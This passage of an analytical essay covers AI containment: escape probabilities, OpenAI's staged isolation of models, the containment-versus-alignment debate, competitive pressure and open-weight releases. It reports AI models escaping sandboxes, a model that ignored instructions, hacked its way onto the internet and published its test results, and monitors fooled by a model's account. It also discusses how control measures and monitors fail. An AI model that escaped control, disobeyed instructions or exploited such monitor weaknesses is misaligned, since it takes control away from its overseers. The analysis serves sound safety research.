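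Securing the boundary will often be more tractable at first, since checking for an open connection takes almost no effort. Later, responding to escapes may become more tractable. To show with 95% confidence that escapes happen in fewer than one run in a million, a developer needs about three million runs without an escape. To show with the same confidence that a response works at least 90% of the time, it needs 29 successful drills in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The response therefore takes far fewer trials to test than the boundary, though drills may be much easier than a real emergency.

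The last row of the table is the most important. Suppose nine in ten escapes come from clumsy agents that stumble on an open connection, and one in ten comes from a skilled agent that finds new flaws and hides its tracks. If one escape is expected, a response that always stops the clumsy agents and never stops the skilled ones works 90% of the time and leaves an expected 0.1 uncontained escapes. The developer then improves the boundary so that clumsy agents can no longer get out. Expected escapes fall from 1 to 0.1, but the response stops none of those that remain. The expected number of uncontained escapes is still 0.1, because the better boundary prevents only escapes that the response would have contained anyway.

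Real failures are probably linked less tightly. Let d be the share of systems beating the better boundary that always defeat the response, and let the response work against the others as before:

U = N × p × [d + (1 − d)(1 − r)].

A fairly small overlap (d = 10%) nearly doubles U, the expected number of uncontained escapes, from 0.01 to 0.019. If d is 50%, U is 0.055. The overlap would also be hard to notice, because a developer learns how well its response works mostly from clumsy escapes.

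A developer can keep d low by making the response depend on different things from the boundary. A power switch that software can't override, a response team from outside the project and a monitor built on another company's model would all help. Some of the industry's plans may raise d. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending model comes from the same family as the escaping one, both may misread the same evidence, much as one of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken account of its environment.

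The calculation leaves out harm that doesn't involve an escape. Making the boundary ten times better would not reduce that harm, but having a person check designs before anyone uses them might.

### How isolation loosens as use widens

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes how the company's safeguards change between a model's first training run and its public release. OpenAI uses four layers throughout: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. Which layers matter most depends on who is using the model.

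| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages on Slack, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring |
| Public release | The files, tools and websites that many different users connect | Alignment, blocking safeguards and investigation afterwards |

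日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's reasons for isolating models most tightly during research. At that stage, the models have not finished their safety training. Researchers also sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do, and once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

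Then employees start using the model for ordinary work. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk because the model can now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before allowing this, the company tests whether the model tries to evade restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. One test replays recorded work from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. Employees who use Codex must normally turn on a reviewer that returns risky-looking actions to them for a decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also monitors all internal use of the model, paying particular attention to attempts to send data out.

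Public release adds users who may want the model to cause harm. OpenAI runs more tests before release, including outside tests for its most capable models. Afterward, it looks for misuse across many accounts at once, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Customers now also control part of the boundary. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, explains that Codex runs commands on the customer's own computer, within file and network limits that the customer controls.

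An agent that answers email has to reach an email server, however good its sandbox is. Escape prevention is therefore most tractable when the model is least useful to people outside the laboratory. The usual defence of isolation is that it gives the developer time to test a model's alignment before loosening its restrictions.

But those tests can miss serious problems, as they did with the long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from internal use. Transformer reports that the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Staff used the failures to build new tests, but the company learned about those failures by giving the model more access. The later stages also rely on monitoring, which OpenAI has found becomes harder as models become more capable.

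### Must containment come before alignment?

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, thinks the industry should put containment before alignment. He uses "containment" for the ability to set and enforce limits on a system's freedom of action, and "alignment" for making it act in humanity's interest. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote in January 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. In his view, alignment without enforceable limits amounts to asking the system to behave well.

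This is convincing as advice about which safeguards to rely on first. A developer can't yet verify that a new model has good aims, so it should put limits in place before finding out, and OpenAI's three stages broadly follow that order. The argument is less convincing as a research plan that leaves alignment until later. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system constantly and "in perpetuity". He adds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and that he has met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to achieve this. If containment alone requires permanent vigilance by everyone, it may be bearable only with progress on alignment.

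Suleyman's own solution is to avoid building the hardest kind of system. He prefers AI that is extremely capable in one field, such as medical diagnosis, and has little autonomy. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes him as saying that Microsoft would stop developing a system that could "run away from us". Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that he wanted governments to license powerful systems. Microsoft competes with the companies he criticises, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

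Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what humans can understand. They want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise that limit as safety methods improve. Limiting ability is also a form of containment and, unlike a sandbox, it still applies wherever the system runs.

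Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at MIRI do not believe any box would hold a superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, makes the broader case behind this view. It argues that AI progress will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that present methods will very likely give it the wrong ones, and that it will substantially surpass people in every capacity. Those capacities would include finding flaws in a box and persuading its guards, so a developer who relies on a box is counting on people to outdo a system that is better than they are at both.

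Critics of containment also expect little warning before an AI system becomes able to escape. Within about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI systems improved as quickly at escaping, the fact that a box held last year's model would be poor evidence that it could hold this year's. But Go has fixed rules and gives both players the same kind of moves, whereas the builders of a box can choose what the system learns, how long it runs and whether to cut its power.

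Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) point to the escapes of 2026 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay marking the first anniversary of the book of that name. These escapes support the claim that boundaries fail against systems well short of superintelligence. They don't establish that every boundary fails, because the agents got out through particular flaws and careless settings. The incomputability theorem doesn't establish this either, because it rules out only perfect prediction of harm.

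The practical disagreement is about what to do now. If no containment method can hold a superintelligence, improving containment may even make matters worse by giving developers the confidence to build one. Bensinger and colleagues want an aggressive policy response instead. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* calls for an international prohibition, on the grounds that no technical method in sight would keep people in control. Critics can answer that companies are already building more capable systems with no treaty in place, and that someone has to contain those systems until a treaty exists.

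Others see containment as a temporary measure that only has to hold until researchers can verify that a system is aligned. Partial success may also be more useful in containment than in alignment, because containment that holds for two years gives researchers two more years to work, while a powerful system whose aims are almost right might still be disastrous.

How much time a box buys depends on what happens inside it. Suppose a boundary has a 1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If the systems behind it improve so fast that the chance of failure doubles every year, the chance of lasting five years is

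0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 72%,

and after a sixth year it falls to about 49%. Containment buys much more time if developers also slow the growth in ability.

Proposals to slow down have the same purpose. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose "Plan A" would replace the current race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, partly to allow time to solve alignment. Paul Christiano, who proposed the encrypted box in 2010, also favours slowing down in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

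Christiano believes the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. If he is right, better aims limited the damage at least as much as better barriers did. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that oversees the company's safety, but he was speaking only for himself.

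### Competitors who contain less

A developer that contains its own systems can still be harmed by another developer's. Suppose five developers each make 100,000 runs. Four have both improvements from the table and can each expect 0.01 uncontained escapes, while the fifth has neither and can expect 0.5. The total is 0.54, and the fifth developer accounts for 93% of it. Making the other four developers' safeguards another ten times better would reduce the total only to 0.504, while bringing the fifth up to their current level would reduce it to 0.05.

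The fifth developer may have little reason to catch up, since a company that skips costly safeguards can release models sooner. Suleyman calls this a collective action problem, in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. OpenAI says its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

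Companies' safety policies reflect this competitive pressure. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

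The argument for such exceptions is serious. If the careful developers stop and the careless one continues, the world's most capable system may end up with the weakest containment. But a company with such an exception will relax its standards when a rival does, which may give the next company a reason to relax its own. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a competitor is close behind, which is when a commitment to pause matters most.

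AI companies behaved somewhat better in 2026 than these policies might suggest. OpenAI stopped its most capable models for 11 days, and Anthropic delayed early training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic says its delay had nothing to do with security incidents. Both companies chose to lose time without any assurance that others would do the same, but the delays were short and neither company committed to another.

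Competition weakens the case for relying on each developer's own boundary more than the case for broad containment, because a well-protected power grid, for example, resists agents from every developer. Common rules would help both strategies, because a safeguard that every competitor must adopt puts none at a disadvantage.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are a harder case. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them. An authorised release isn't an escape, but it has the same lasting effect as a theft of the weights. The developer can't shut down the copies, monitor what they do or repair a dangerous fault in all of them. If somebody removes a model's safeguards and shares the modified version, the developer may never find out.

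The only way to prevent such a model from escaping is not to publish it. Any measure taken after publication is part of broad containment. The largest models still need expensive processors, so the companies that rent these out could refuse customers who use a model for attacks. People can also fix weaknesses in the software, power stations and laboratories that a hostile user might target. These measures protect against any capable model, whoever made it and whether or not it escaped.

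In its policy paper on defence, OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period when defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair flaws before the same hacking abilities become widely available. The length of this window depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 Linux flaws from OpenAI's October search by the end of the ten-day project. At that pace they would need about five months to fix them all, and users would then have to install the repairs. If open-weight models could find the same flaws six months later, the maintainers would just have finished, but with a three-month lag about 400 flaws would still be open.

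The lag between a leading company's model and an equally capable public one also limits how much time containment can give researchers. A company might contain a dangerous model for two years, but if someone else publishes an equally capable one after six months, containment has kept that capability from the public for only six months. Governments could ban the release of the most capable models' weights, but a ban would lengthen the lag only if it applied in every country able to train such models, and it would not affect copies people already had.
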